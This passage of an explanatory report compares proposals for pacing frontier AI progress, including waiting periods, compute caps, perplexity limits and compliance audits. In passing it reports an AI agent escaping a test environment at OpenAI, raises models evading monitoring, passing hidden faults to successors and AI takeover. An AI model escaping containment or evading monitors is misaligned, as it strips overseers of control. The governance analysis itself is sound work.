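Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Both analyses used a model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

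By the same model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the later run produces a better model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

In September, Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed wait would fall far short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would total just 84 days.

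A wait can be useful even if it hardly changes the date of superintelligence. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, for instance through the training data it writes, and a wait gives testers a chance to find the fault first.

### A cap on computing

Tadepalli, who attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to extra chips, favors rules that restrict research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026) describe such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would move chips from work that makes AI more capable to other uses, mainly safety research and serving customers. In their example, capabilities work falls from 64 to 19 percent of the company's computing, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

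How much this slows research depends on how well labor can replace chips. The next table shows the effect of cutting experiment compute to 30 percent of its former level, using the CES function with equal weights for labor and experiments. Each figure is the new pace as a share of the pace without the cut.

| σ | With today's labor | With 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 30% |
| 0.71 | 51% | 34% |
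| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 92% |

The elasticity makes little difference with today's labor but matters a great deal once AI has made labor plentiful. If chips and labor are complements, the cap becomes more effective as AI workers multiply, but a shortage of chips would have slowed research anyway. If labor easily replaces experiments, an explosion is more likely and the cap hardly slows it.

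Larsen and Dean avoid much of this problem by counting the chips that run AI researchers as well as those that run experiments. If AI does nearly all the research and the company has 30 percent of the chips for both, it can do about 30 percent as much research, whatever σ is. Better algorithms would still let it do more with those chips over time.

They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to put more lasting rules in place.

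*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and combining the two as best. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period that starts today does little at first because the previous model is nearly as good. The waiting period matters more as the gap between successive models grows.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

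In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their two principles, described in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

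They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. It describes how well a base model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures. Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it also reflects better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred it to a measure of computing alone for this reason.

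Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures too. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to oaoage's summary in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a company can change its loss figure by changing its training or the test format, and a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

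Past models support the first point. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but both reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored higher. A limit on loss set just below 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

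Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best models' capability (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies, such a limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. It might slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

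Kaplan's alternative, according to oaoage, is to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would be harder to game, but companies would have to agree on three measurements instead of one, and METR could estimate the speedup only within a wide range.

### Using the time

A delay makes AI safer only if people do something useful with it. Anthropic's 14-day delay is just long enough for an outside test like the one METR ran on Mythos 5.1, which took 10 business days. Even 90 days would have been too short for METR's review of the August risk report, which came out 113 days after the date it assessed.

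Anthropic's version of the wait bars a new model only from research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so staff can still use it for other work. This is useful because the most worrying behavior of Mythos Preview appeared during ordinary use, and two weeks of closely monitored use may reveal more than two weeks of tests. However, the wait does not prevent harm from that use.

Doing more safety research may reduce risk more than slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a company can take chips for safety work from either its customers or capability research. Taking them from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to develop before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks at each capability level for longer. In the baseline case, doing more safety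 work early with customers' chips reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. The best rule that also slows capability research reduces it by less than one additional percentage point.

This result is a serious challenge to anyone who values delay for its own sake, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces benefits, which nobody has measured. Gan's regulator also has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out the very long delays that Lifland thinks are necessary.

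### Rivals who don't wait

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main practical obstacle, a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said in June it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

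By the end of November, the company had adopted its short wait without such an agreement. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So companies can accept some delay without their rivals doing the same. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. But a company's willingness to wait two weeks is weak evidence that it would wait a year.

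It is harder to get other countries to agree to a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was no chance of one, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to it. Musk later backed Amodei's September call, Axios reported in December, but supporting a proposal is much easier than following it.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. As AI takes over research, chips will run the researchers as well as their experiments, so the US lead in computing should increasingly become a lead in research speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced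 algorithms to steal.

A strict cap would use up much of that advantage. If American companies cut the share of computing they use for capabilities from 64 percent to 19 percent and Chinese companies kept theirs at 64, the American lead in chips for capability research would fall from 9 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. If three American companies then divided their chips equally and China pooled all of its own, each American company would have slightly fewer than the Chinese pool. Parrack lists pooling among the objections to the argument, along with the failure of export controls.

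A wait of two or three months is much easier to reconcile with competition than the many years Lifland wants. Lifland accepts that the American lead is far shorter than that, and so would pause research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

### Progress that piles up

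A rule that postponed large training runs could make improvements pile up and arrive all at once, as may have happened with OpenAI's Spud. The next model would arrive later but differ more from anything testers had seen.

A waiting period causes less of this, because companies can keep training and testing new models throughout. A compute cap reduces the number of experiments, so fewer improvements accumulate. But the company still owns the chips it has moved to serving customers. If it raised capability research from 19 percent of its computing back to 64 percent on the day a cap ended, the computing for that research would more than triple. Raising the cap in small steps would avoid this jump.

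### How to check that companies comply

Each rule gives an auditor something different to verify.

| Rule | What an auditor has to confirm | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When each model finished training and which model each research job used | Using the new model on unreported chips |
| Compute cap | How many chips the company has and what each large job was for | Calling capability research safety research |
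| Perplexity limit | Every base model's score on the same unseen text | Adjusting training or the test to shift the score |
| Safeguards before each limit | Whether people can really monitor the model | Choosing tests that are easy to pass |

The third row would require new arrangements even if every company were honest. Each company currently measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the scores improve but not the scores themselves.

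Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of pacing, including a waiting period, needs verified accounts of how companies use their chips. Otherwise a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. In Larsen and Dean's version, the company logs every job and the chips, model and data used for it. AI systems and people then classify the jobs, and an independent auditor checks the published totals.

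In their supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company capped at 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

A company might get around Amodei's proposal without hidden chips by releasing many small improvements and arguing that none of them was "significantly" more capable than the last. It might also use a new model to train a smaller one and then put the smaller one to work. The definition in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* blocks both moves because it restricts researchers to AI no more capable than what the company had trained by an earlier date. An auditor would then have to measure capability as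 well as check dates.

Compute caps are difficult to apply to projects that make AI both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all of these as capability research. That closes a loophole, but it makes useful safety work compete for the capped chips.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had a chilly reception outside Anthropic more generally.

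The charge best fits the plan's risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators, which cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic. A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect. Anthropic's own version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company still catching up would not have to wait and could narrow the gap while the leader waited.

Models that anyone can download are a harder case, because once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop other people from using the model for AI research. To enforce a waiting period, a government would have to delay the model's release. If the rule instead covered only research inside the company that made the model, competitors could start using the model for their own research before the company could. Sacks had warned earlier in the year that what he called the "reg capture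 agenda" could lead to an attempt to ban downloadable models, To Vima reported.
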